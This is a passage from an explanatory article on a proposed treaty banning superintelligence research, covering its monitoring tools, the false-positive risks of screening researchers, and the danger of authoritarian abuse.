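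Governments could try to stop such models from spreading by requiring better security for weights and restricting their publication. But Scher doubts that companies can keep weights from well-resourced states, and nobody can recall published weights. Software on declared chips could read models' inputs and outputs and flag banned research. AI companies already screen conversations this way for help with biological weapons. Monitoring AI systems also raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring scientists, though the same software would read users' messages.

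### Surveillance and repression

Some of the tools in the catalogue would be oppressive if misused. They include monitoring software on researchers' work computers, workplace phone bans, undercover agents who offer scientists illegal jobs, and lie-detector tests. The draft treaty also suggests monitoring whether and where experts are employed. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

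Even honest authorities would harm innocent people. Suppose 50 of 50,000 monitored researchers are doing banned work, and a screening program flags 80 per cent of those 50 and 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 40 guilty people and about 500 innocent ones. If governments extended it to the 10 million or more people who know some AI, it would flag about 100,000 innocent people, each of whom might face an interview or a search.

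The crime would also be vaguely defined. The MIRI team admits that its definition of AI may be too broad and might need changes to exclude spellcheckers. The United States does have a precedent for banning ideas. Since 1946, it has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb but then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this rule is constitutional.

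The MIRI team replies that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. The team proposes to limit abuse through international control, narrowly defined powers and openness about how states use them. The argument is strong for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is distant or unlikely would be accepting a definite loss of liberty to guard against it.

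The safeguards would also be weakest under authoritarian governments, where people need them most. In a democracy, courts can rule a search improper and newspapers can report it. An authoritarian government could accuse a dissident scientist of banned research and present the arrest as compliance with the treaty. The draft forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, but such a government could charge them with an unrelated offense.

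The tools differ greatly in how much they intrude. Tracking new chips from the factory mostly affects a few companies, and Scher considers whistleblower schemes minimally invasive. He also suggests that software could review a company's code and report only possible violations, so inspectors would not read the rest. Governments could rely mainly on these tools and allow searches of individuals only with a judge's approval. That would protect most researchers, but a small project on eight chips would have a good chance of escaping notice.
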